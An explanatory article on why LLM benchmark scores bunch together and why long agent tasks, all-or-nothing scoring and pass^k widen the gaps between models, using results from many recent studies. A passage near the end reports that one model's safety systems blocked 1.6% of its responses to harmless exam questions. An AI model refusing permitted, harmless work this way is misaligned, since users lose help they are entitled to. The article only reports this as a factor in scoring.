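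Models with similar scores on one benchmark can differ widely on another in the same field. PubMedQA has a model use the abstract of a medical study to answer the study's research question with yes, no or maybe. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on it, and all of them scored between 74.8% and 81.6%. But the same models ranged from 67.5% to 94.7% on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. On PubMedQA, Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest MedQA score, beat DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had one of the highest. So the models are not equally good at medicine, and with scores around 80%, they probably haven't mastered PubMedQA either. Their scores may cluster because many of the "maybe" labels are debatable, or because the task needs little of the knowledge that separates the models on other benchmarks. Finding out would require checking the questions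 they missed.

### The models have mastered the task

Scores near the ceiling have little room to differ. If one model makes half as many mistakes as another, the gap is 20 points when they score 60% and 80%, but only 1 point when they score 98% and 99%.

The top scores on GPQA Diamond are now bunched near the maximum. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of September 2026, the top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The test has 198 questions, so first and third place are one and a half questions apart. The standard error of that difference is 2.2 points, or about 4.4 questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that it is obsolete to test models with text-only questions that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours at most.

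A high score alone doesn't prove mastery, because a model could have memorised the answers. Experts can help check by reviewing the answers that are still marked wrong. If the models have mastered the task, few of those answers will be real mistakes.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined six physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on existing exercises and exams, physicists reviewed 152 failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. In one case, the grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity. After the team removed faulty questions and changed the grading, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 84.8% and 94.6% on these benchmarks.

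This is good evidence of near-mastery, but the source material is public, so the models may have seen some of it in training. The physicists also reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so removing the faulty ones favours that model. With them removed, it rose from last of the three to first on PHYBench, and from second to first on UGPhysics.

### The answer key is wrong

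Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key lower the ceiling on scores and narrow the gaps between models. If 10% of the key is wrong, a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to about 9.

Error rates vary widely between benchmarks. Reviewers in a project called MMLU-Redux relabelled questions from all 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark now mostly of historical interest. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 MMLU questions to those labels and found that the reviewers had marked 9 (2.4%) as flawed. With so few flawed questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 4.5%, and some subjects have much higher error rates than others.

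Humanity's Last Exam has far more errors. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, which made the exam with the Center for AI Safety, checked a health-focused subset itself and found an error rate of 18%.

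*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, approving 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders ignore. Model scores give a rough estimate of the share of items whose question or answer changed. The revisions raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 points on the whole text-only exam and by 38 points on those items. If its score on the rest stayed the same, the changed items make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the exam. The same calculation for the other six models in the paper's table gives 24% to 29%.

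The exam's selection process probably contributed. It accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which favors difficult questions but also questions with wrong answer keys, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, contributors submitted over 70,000 questions and 13,000 passed this filter. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys, nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass, and they would make up more than a quarter of the 13,000. Human reviewers then screened the questions that passed, but spent only a few minutes on each.

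GPQA Diamond has no well-established error rate, but the scores suggest a limit on it. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, so its answers differ from the answer key on about 7 of the 198 questions. Either the key has no more than about 7 errors, or the model gives the same wrong answer as the key on some questions.

The second possibility matters for any score near a ceiling. Suppose that 10 of the 100 answers in a test's key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90, so a model that scores 94 must have matched at least four of the wrong answers. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker of Tamil has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right and warns that accuracy much above that would mean agreeing with labelling errors. A model might do this because it has memorised the key or because it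 shares a misconception with the person who wrote the question, and in either case the extra score doesn't reflect extra ability.

The ceiling can be higher than 100% minus the error rate, though. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark on UK public health guidance, reviewers checked 800 questions and estimated that 5.5% were invalid. Most of these had two defensible answers, so a good model would pick the expected one about half the time. The estimated ceiling is therefore about 97% instead of 94.5%.

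Wrong keys clearly lower scores, but there is less evidence that they make scores bunch together. In the data from Zhai and colleagues, seven models spanned 20.5 points before the corrections and 19.2 after, in the same order. The physics results are mixed:

| Benchmark | Spread before correction (points) | Spread after (points) | Scores after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 20.0 | 2.6 | 87.6–90.2% |
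| UGPhysics | 8.3 | 4.3 | 87.8–92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 10.5 | 9.2 | 78.1–87.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 5.5 | 9.8 | 84.8–94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 6.3 | 13.8 | 64.9–78.7% |
| CritPt | 14.6 | 32.9 | 54.6–87.5% |

On PHYBench, most of the original spread came from the grader, and it vanished with better grading. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the corrected test separated the three models much more widely. These comparisons are rough, because the corrected tests have fewer questions, and for CritPt the grading also changed. (Coding benchmarks can have similar faults in their tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes fundamental design problems in SWE-bench Verified.)

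### Multiple choice rewards guessing

If a model knows a share $a$ of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, its expected score is:

$$s = a + \frac{1-a}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75a$$

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions it can't answer gets a quarter of them right, which shrinks every difference in knowledge by a quarter. Two models that know 80% and 70% of the answers score 85% and 77.5%, so a 10-point gap becomes 7.5 points. On a 500-question test, this reduces the gap from 3.7 standard errors to 3.1, and the test would need about 45% more questions to separate the models as clearly as it would without guessing.

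Real models can do better than blind guessing by ruling out some options or recognising the right one. To measure how much the options help, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 medical questions with and without them, using another model to grade the free-text answers. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options. Blind guessing on the questions they missed would have raised 50.9% only to about 63%, so the options help in other ways too. Part of the drop may come from questions that don't work without options, such as one that asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing. The expected answer is CRISPR, but there are other such tools.

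The study also compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six developers. The larger models led by an average of 10.1 points with the choices and 13.4 points without them, and the gap widened for all six developers. The ratio of these averages is very close to the formula's three-quarters, though this is partly luck, since the models weren't guessing blindly. With only six pairs, the widening stays significant under one standard correction for the number of tests in the study, but not under a stricter one. The widening disappears when the gap is measured in odds instead of percentage points, because the multiple-choice scores are near their ceiling, so the effects of guessing and the ceiling are hard to separate.

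Offering more answer options reduces the effect of guessing. With ten options, guessing shrinks the gap between two models' scores by only a tenth. Removing the options avoids guessing altogether, but the open-ended benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were about as saturated as the closed-ended ones.

### Every model gets the same questions right

A question helps compare two models only if exactly one of them answers it correctly. If $k$ of $m$ models answer correctly, each of those $k$ differs from each of the $m-k$ that failed, so the question distinguishes the models in $k(m-k)$ pairs.

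In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) applied this count to twelve models and 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Twelve models make 66 pairs. A question that all twelve get right splits none of them. An easy question that eleven models get right splits $11 \times 1 = 11$ pairs, all involving the one model that failed. A mid-difficulty question that six models get right splits $6 \times 6 = 36$ pairs, more than half the total.

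All twelve models got the same 143 questions right and all missed another 5, so these 148 questions (36.5% of the test) did not separate any pair of models. The 134 questions that between four and nine models got right made up a third of the test but accounted for 68.9% of all the splits between models.

In the two studies that counted the questions every model answered correctly, the share was 35% (Pall's study) and 47% (the medical study, which tested twelve models on 3,076 questions). Neither is the majority that people sometimes claim, but both studies included fairly weak models. The four best models in the medical study disagreed on only 445 questions, or 14%, so any ranking of those four depends on these questions.

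Questions that every model gets right make gaps look smaller without destroying much information. In Pall's study, the best model got 59 more questions right than the worst. That gap is 14.5 points on the full test, but would be 23 points on the 258 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. The evidence for a difference between two models would be the same, because a paired test doesn't count questions on which both have the same result. Deleting the easy questions would therefore make a leaderboard look more spread out without making it more reliable. To separate models better, the benchmark's owners have to replace the easy questions with ones of medium difficulty.

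The count also gives every split equal weight, even when the weaker model was lucky or the answer key was wrong.

### Developers train for the same tests

If every developer's training data include a benchmark's questions, or a lot of similar practice material, all the models' scores will rise towards the ceiling together. If only one developer did this, its model would pull ahead and the spread would grow. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* argues that test data in training probably contributes to saturation. This is plausible, but outsiders can rarely test it directly because they can't see the training data.

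Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for indirect evidence of memorisation by showing each model only the answer choices and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest 9.3%. Models that reconstructed more questions also tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.87, which could be a sign of memorisation.

Follow-up checks suggest otherwise. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it judged that 107 of them could be worked out from the answer choices and textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. In another check, models saw the first half of a question and had to complete it word for word. Telling them which dataset it came from made almost no difference.

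So these models show little sign of having memorised the questions verbatim. But a developer can tune a model on thousands of exam-style questions without including any from the real test, and neither check would detect that. This kind of tuning may affect the gaps between models, but nobody has measured the effect well.

### The leading models really are close

Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and can read much of the same published work, so their best models may well have similar abilities. The medical study offers some support for this. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the six larger models scored within 4.4 points of one another, while the six smaller ones spanned 23.4 points. The best score was 83.8%, so the larger models' scores weren't close merely because they were near the maximum, although errors in the answer key could have limited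 them.

Some general benchmarks still separate the top models. On the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard kept by Scale Labs, the leader scores 54.8% and the next five models score between 44.3% and 46.5%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Those five are roughly tied, but the leader is clearly ahead of them. In the physics table, the same three models are 2.6 points apart on the corrected PHYBench but 13.8 points apart on the corrected HLE-Physics, where they have more room to differ.

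There is evidence that leading models have converged on particular kinds of questions, but it doesn't establish that they have converged in general. On those questions, a buyer can reasonably choose on price. In the medical study, DeepSeek V4 Flash was 1.5 points behind the best model overall and cost one-seventh as much.

### Four checks, in order

1. **Audit the key.** The most useful questions to review first are those that the best models miss or disagree on. For the medical study, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed and 60 of the 445 that divided the top four, but none of a random 60 that every model had solved. Removing all 125 flagged questions raised each model's score by 2 to 3 points and barely changed the order. A sample of solved questions is still necessary, because otherwise the audit can't find cases where the models agree with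 a wrong key. Statistical screening can help to choose questions for review. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a screen based on how models' results on different questions correlate, which led an expert to 16 invalid questions that earlier revisions had missed. But screening can't replace the experts: the automatic signals in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* caught only two to four of the nine flawed MMLU questions.

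2. **Count the questions that split the models.** This should cover only the models that someone actually wants to compare, without weaker ones that inflate the count. If only a few dozen sound questions split the leaders, the test is too easy or too hard for them.

3. **Compare sub-scores.** An average can hide larger differences in one part of a test. In Pall's study, scores spanned 14.5 points overall but 35.9 points on the 92 numerical questions. This looks like a much better test, but with so few questions the gap is 5.6 standard errors, almost the same as the 5.5 for the whole benchmark. Some of it was also due to formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest numerical score under strict text matching, but it came first overall when a judge model decided whether the answers were right. Under the judge, the overall spread fell to 7.6 points.

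4. **Try fresh questions of the same kind.** These should be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange. All the models in the medical study did worse on MedBullets, a newer set of clinical cases, than on MedQA, and the spread among the larger models grew from 5.9 to 9.9 points. But the newer cases may simply be harder, and they have been online since 2022, so the models could have seen them too. New questions also need their own audit. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in older benchmarks had carried over into newer ones, sometimes across many generated variants. *VeRA* (2026), a method for generating new variants of problems, includes a test of whether a judge model can tell the computed answer from altered ones. On 50 competition problems, it let through one bad item and rejected three good ones.

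If scores fall sharply on new questions of equal difficulty, the models were relying on familiarity with the old ones. If scores stay near the ceiling, the models have probably mastered the task. If scores stay close together but well below the ceiling, and there are enough sound questions to detect a difference, the models are about equally good at the task.

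## Why tasks with many steps widen the gaps between models

A model that makes half as many mistakes as another may lead by only one point on an easy general benchmark, but it can lead by 25 points on long tasks because every step is another chance to fail. This is the usual explanation for the wide gaps on agent benchmarks, though it depends on assumptions that real agents often break. It also implies that the gaps will narrow again on very long tasks.

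### How small differences compound

Suppose a task has $k$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \underbrace{p \times p \times \cdots \times p}_{k \text{ times}} = p^k$$

The table compares two models that get 99% and 98% of steps right. The last column gives the gap between them, measured in standard errors, on a test of 500 such tasks.

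| Steps per task | 99% model | 98% model | Gap (points) | Gap (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 24.1 | 7.9 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 24.8% | 25.2 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 1.8% | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 | 1.8 |

With one step per task, the gap is 1 point and the test can't separate the models. The gap grows to 24 points at 50 steps and peaks at about 25 points near 69 steps. Then it shrinks, because the stronger model's score keeps falling while the weaker model's score is already low and can't fall much further. At 500 steps both models score under 1%, and the test again can't separate them.

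The gap peaks at 25 points because one model's error rate is twice the other's. Doubling the error rate per step roughly squares a model's score, since 0.98 is almost exactly 0.99 × 0.99. If the stronger model scores $x$, the weaker one scores about $x^2$, and the difference $x - x^2$ is largest when $x$ is one half. Two models with error rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would have the same peak gap, but at about 690 steps. The task length that best separates two models therefore depends on their error rates, and tasks have to get longer as models improve.

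Two models with nearly equal error rates per step get similar scores however many steps a task has. If one makes 10% more errors per step than the other, their success rates never differ by more than about 3.5 percentage points. Long tasks separate models better when both error rates are tiny but one is much larger than the other, because a short test would give both models almost the same score.

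Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same effect as a horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and solving for $H$ gives

$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At a 50% success rate, the horizon is about 69 steps for the 99% model and 34 for the 98% model. One percentage point of accuracy doubles the length of task the model can manage. The effect is much weaker at low accuracy, where going from 80% to 90% moves the horizon only from about 3 steps to 7. (METR's time horizons apply a similar idea to tasks measured in skilled-human time.)

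Sinha and colleagues tested this on a deliberately repetitive task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, told it which words to look up, and asked for a running total. When the models had to do everything in one response, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If these are 50% horizons, the formula implies error rates of about 0.03% and 0.16% per step. Separating two models with those error rates would take about 4,600 single-step questions.

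### Better separation per task, but not per step

With 500 tasks, the 69-step test in the table separates the two models by 8.5 standard errors and the one-step test by 1.3. But the longer test contains 34,500 steps in total. If the benchmark's owners could turn each step into a separate question, the 1-point gap between the models would be 10.8 standard errors.

Grading only the final outcome of a long task loses information. A run that goes wrong at step 5 gets the same zero as one that goes wrong at step 65, although the second is better evidence of a reliable model. So while a long task separates models better than a short one, grading the same amount of work piece by piece would separate them at least as well.

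The individual steps of a long task are often hard to grade separately. The right action at step 40 of a coding task depends on what the agent did in the first 39, so to test that step alone, someone has to prepare a correct starting point. Writing and checking 500 long tasks may also be less work than writing 34,500 good questions. A model's owner who pays for every step has less reason to prefer long tasks.

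### An experiment with six models

In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 105 command-line tasks in which later work depends on earlier work. An AI agent wrote each task inside a real software environment, in three to six segments. It carried out each segment before writing it down, then started the next from the resulting state. Every segment was meant to include at least one step where the usual approach goes wrong, which a model can discover only by running the commands. The model receives one segment at a time, and its run ends at the first segment it fails.

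| Model | Whole tasks passed | Average share of segments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 38% |

Huang and colleagues calculated the share of runs reaching each segment of a six-segment task that passed it, then averaged these shares with a geometric mean. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 88% per segment and GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 74%. Over all six segments, 47% of Claude's runs and 16% of GLM's passed everything. The gap between the models therefore grew from 14 points per segment to 31 points over the whole task, and the ratio of their pass rates rose from 1.2 to almost 3.

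These figures are guaranteed to fit the $p^k$ formula, because raising the geometric mean of the six pass rates to the sixth power gives their product, which is the share of runs that passed all six segments. The study shows how large the effect of compounding can be on realistic tasks, but it doesn't show that the segments were equally hard or that success on one had no effect on the next.

In the last column of the table, the average share of segments completed ranges from 38% to 70%, a spread of 32 points. The share of whole tasks passed has a spread of 30 points. Counting only whole tasks therefore mainly raised the ratio between the best and worst models, from 1.8 to 2.8, without widening the gap in points.

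But this partial credit already includes some compounding, because it counts only the segments a model passed before its first failure. A model that fails the first segment gets no chance at the other five. Ending the run at the first failure was enough to widen the gaps, even without all-or-nothing scoring.

The test's published averages also don't separate the three best models, which are within 7 points of one another. With 105 tasks, the difference between two scores near 45% has a standard error of roughly 7 points, if each task counts once. Of the 90 tasks that all six models attempted, 29 were solved by none of them, so those 29 didn't help separate the models.

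### Agents can recover from errors

The $p^k$ formula assumes that any error fails the whole task, which is realistic in some environments but not others. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) compared models on three small games. In one, the model removes items from a list from left to right, and a wrong removal makes success impossible. In another, it searches a tree for a value, and a wrong turn takes extra time but the model can go back.

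On long versions of these games, models could choose a correct action on more than 60% of steps and still almost never finish the task. The gap between step accuracy and task success was largest in the list game. Rakhsha and colleagues attribute this to the game's irreversible mistakes. Most of their results come from Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's leading models, but the distinction between reversible and irreversible mistakes should apply to any model.

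Recovery can be built into the formula. If a model notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, its effective success rate per step is

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

If both models in the first example repaired half of their errors, their rates would rise from 99% and 98% to 99.5% and 99%. The largest possible gap would still be about 25 points, but would occur at about 138 steps.

The gap widens more when models differ in how well they recover from errors. Suppose two models both get 98% of steps right at the first attempt, but one repairs 80% of its errors and the other 20%. Their effective success rates per step are then 99.6% and 98.4%. They would tie on a test of first attempts at single steps, but score 76% and 33% on a 69-step task. The long task measures an ability that the short test leaves out, which is a better reason for using long tasks than compounding alone.

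How often current agents recover from mistakes is less clear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

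This suggests that agents missed many opportunities to recover. But the sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes any in which an agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed. The study therefore can't show how often agents recover, or whether stronger models recover more often.

### Earlier work can make later work harder

The formula also assumes that step 50 is no harder than step 1. Sinha and colleagues found that later steps were harder in the running-total task, this time giving the models one word per turn and no room to reason before answering. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would produce that result only if step accuracy were about 95.5% or less, well below the model's accuracy on the first step.

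Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To look for another cause, researchers edited the history to include more or fewer wrong answers. Models made more new errors when the history contained more wrong answers, even at the same turn. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Among models that didn't reason, larger ones pulled further ahead of smaller ones as the number of turns grew, which is direct evidence that longer tasks can widen gaps.

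Models also make different kinds of errors as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and robot-manipulation tasks. On longer tasks, bad planning and forgotten information accounted for a larger share of the failures. A constant chance of error per step would not produce that shift. An AI judge labeled the failures, although it agreed well with a human on a sample of 40 runs.

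Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to tell ordinary compounding from these other effects. Suppose a coding agent makes each of four repairs successfully 80% of the time when someone tests them separately. Compounding alone predicts that it will complete all four $0.8^4$, or 41%, of the time. If it actually does so only 10% of the time, then something else is going wrong. The "horizon residual" measures the discrepancy:

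$$\Gamma_H = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}} = \ln\frac{0.41}{0.10} = 1.41$$

A residual of zero means that success on the separate parts predicts success on the whole task. A negative residual means that the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes. A positive residual means that it did worse, which could be due to a confusing history, damaged code or losing track of the goal. Identifying the cause requires another experiment, such as giving the agent a clean history and seeing whether the residual falls.

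The four-repair numbers are invented, and Peng and colleagues found no existing study that makes the full comparison. Two coding benchmarks come close.

#### ChainSWE

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 chains of real bugs from Python projects, 304 bugs in total, in which successive fixes touch the same code. The models worked under two conditions. In one, each bug started from code in which the project's developers had correctly fixed all the earlier bugs. In the other, it started from code containing the model's own earlier edits.

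Across three ways of managing context, the seven models fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own. Starting from correct code, GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves. Starting from its own code, it fixed 63%, 41% and 28%. The most common problem that Jin and colleagues could trace was an earlier fix that left out changes a later one needed.

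But the models' average success rate at completing whole chains fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%, so most of the harm must have been in chains they would have failed anyway. This harm shows up when each bug is scored separately but barely affects an all-or-nothing score for the chain.

The horizon residual here depends on how one calculates expected success. Multiplying GPT-5.5's three rates from correct code predicts that it will complete 33% of chains. It completed about 23% when working on its own code, a residual of 0.37. But when every bug started from correct code, it still fixed all the bugs in only 24% of chains. Measured against that figure, the residual is 0.04. Multiplying averages from different chains can mislead, and Peng and colleagues recommend making the prediction within each task first.

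Whether inherited errors widened the gaps between models is also unclear. These are the results for the simplest setup, in which the model keeps its full history within each bug:

| Model | Bugs fixed from correct code | Bugs fixed from its own code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.1% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 64.8% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.5% | 40.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.8% | 41.8% |
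| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.8% | 29.6% |

Across all seven models, the spread narrowed from 26.3 points to 19.4. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each lost about 30% of their successes, which shrank the gap between them by a similar proportion. Without DeepSeek, the spread widened from 7.3 points to 12.5, or from roughly 1.9 standard errors to 3.1. Of these six models, Gemini's score fell the most and GPT-5.5's the least. This comparison is weak evidence because it leaves out a model after seeing the results, but it shows that harder conditions can separate models with similar scores while bringing a distant one closer.

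#### SWE-Milestone

The decline was even larger in *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which follows the development of seven software projects through 98 milestones, each a group of related changes that add up to one piece of functionality. Models scored over 80% when each milestone started from the project's real code. When they had to keep building on their own work, the best score was 38.0%. On the project scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

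These scores combine the share of required new tests that pass with a measure of how rarely the agent breaks tests that used to pass, so they are not success rates. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate while the damage to existing functions built up.

The 15 combinations of model and harness scored between 13.5% and 38.0% on continuous work, a spread of 24.6 points. If all of them would have scored above 80% on separate milestones, their scores there could differ by at most 20 points. Continuous work would then have widened the spread in points, but by much less than it lowered the scores.

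### Many turns are not the whole explanation

An agent may take more turns on a task than the task needs. A turn is one reply, which may contain a whole script of commands. To find out how many turns a task needs, Huang and colleagues told models how many they had and stopped them at that limit. They tried limits from 1 to 80 turns and defined the task's depth as the smallest limit under which at least one of two models passed.

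The experiment used 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and one of the models had solved 37 of them without a turn limit. The median depth of the solved tasks was one turn, so a model could pass at least half of them by writing every command in its first reply, without reading any output. Nearly nine in ten needed no more than three turns. Without a limit, the same model's shortest successful run on each task took a median of eight turns.

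The sample left out tasks that needed special hardware or large downloads, and tasks that no model had passed in earlier published results. Some of the excluded tasks may need more turns. Even so, leading models have scored far apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and needing many turns can't be the main reason if so many of its tasks need only one.

The steps in the $p^k$ formula don't have to be turns, though. On tasks that it could pass in one turn, a model wrote about twice as much text when limited to one turn as when it had no limit. It reasoned about the environment instead of looking at it, and a mistake anywhere in that reasoning could still ruin the script. A mistake anywhere can also ruin a long mathematical proof on a general benchmark. The number of things that have to go right before the grader awards a mark may matter more than the number of turns.

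Depth helps predict which tasks are hard. Among the solved Terminal-Bench tasks, deeper ones had lower pass rates in other models' published results, with a rank correlation of −0.49 after controlling for the length of the reference solution. Across these tasks and a second human-curated set, the number of turns a model took did not improve the prediction once depth was known. But hard tasks separate models only if some of the models can solve them.

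### All-or-nothing scoring creates gaps by itself

Most agent benchmarks give no partial credit. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a change that fixes the bug but breaks one other test scores zero. Applying the same rule to a general benchmark would also widen the gaps between models. If each question has ten independent parts, and two models get 99% and 98% of the parts right, their scores differ by 1 point when each part earns a mark, but by 8.7 points when only a fully correct answer counts.

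*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a related argument. Earlier researchers had reported that some abilities, such as adding large numbers, appeared suddenly once models reached a certain size. The usual score counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. With credit for nearly right answers, the improvement looked gradual. A small, steady gain in accuracy per digit had produced a sudden jump in the share of perfect answers.

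The gap under strict scoring is still useful if people care about perfect answers. For example, a customer who wants a bug fixed without breaking anything else has good reason to ignore partial credit. But a gap of 8.7 points on whole answers doesn't show that one model is much better at each part.

Strict scoring can also make gaps smaller. On SWE-Milestone, the share of milestones that agents completed perfectly varied by about 12 points, half the spread of the more lenient score. Nearly all of these strict scores were near the bottom of the scale, which helps explain why they separated so few pairs of models in Cuadron and Gupta's comparison.

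The order also changed. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of perfect milestones, 13.4%, but a lenient score of only 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the OpenHands harness, had the highest lenient score, 38.0%, but completed only 8.5% of milestones perfectly. With 98 milestones, a 5-point difference between scores this low could easily be chance, so the strict ranking is less reliable.

### Requiring a model to succeed every time

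Another way to make a test stricter is to ask the same question several times and give credit only if every answer is right. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Testers usually make more than $k$ attempts and count the ways of choosing $k$ of them. If a model succeeds on $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

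A model that succeeds on five of six attempts has a pass@1 of 83%. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts exclude the failed one.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one question and three close variants that may have different answers. The models answered in a single response without tools, so this is a general benchmark, and neither a harness nor a long series of actions can explain the gaps between their scores.

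The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total. The five leading models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 86% on this measure, with a wider spread between them. The last column of the table shows the gap between the first and fifth models in standard errors, estimated from the published confidence intervals.

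| Score | Range among the five leaders | Spread (points) | Spread (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 95.6–97.8% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| pass^4, single questions | 93.8–97.5% | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| pass^4, whole families | 80.5–92.4% | 11.9 | 3.0 |

The spread became more than five times as large in points but grew by only about 60% in standard errors, because the score for whole families is also much noisier. That was still enough to move the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra, in first place, and Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth, from just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors to well above it.

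Both scores used the same answers, so the extra separation under the stricter score came from a difference in consistency rather than from more data. The two models were almost equally likely to get a question right at least once in four attempts, at 97.9% and 97.0%, but Astra was more likely to get it right every time. Averaging over attempts partly hides this difference, because a model that always fails the same 3% of questions gets the same pass@1 as one that fails every question 3% of the time.

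This also shows why $p^k$ can overstate the widening. If all 16 attempts at a family were independent, with the same chance of success on every question, Astra's 97.8% would become 70% and Carbon's 95.6% would become 49%, a gap of 21 points. The actual scores were 92.4% and 80.5%, a gap of 11.9 points. The gap was smaller because both models' failures were concentrated on a few questions that they tended to get wrong repeatedly, and a question that a model always gets wrong can make it fail only one family.

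The gaps became very large between less closely matched models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on whole families. Part of the difference arose because Anthropic's safety systems blocked 1.6% of Opus 5.5's responses, even though the questions were harmless. A single blocked response among the 16 is enough to fail a family. Kelly and colleagues calculate that counting the blocked responses as correct would raise Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%, closing 4.4 points of the gap.

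## Whether agent benchmarks separate models more in a fair comparison

A fair comparison of general and agent benchmarks uses the same models on both, with scores from about the same month and comparable settings, and divides each gap between models by its standard error. If two leaderboards list different models, a wider gap on one is weak evidence that its benchmark separates models more.

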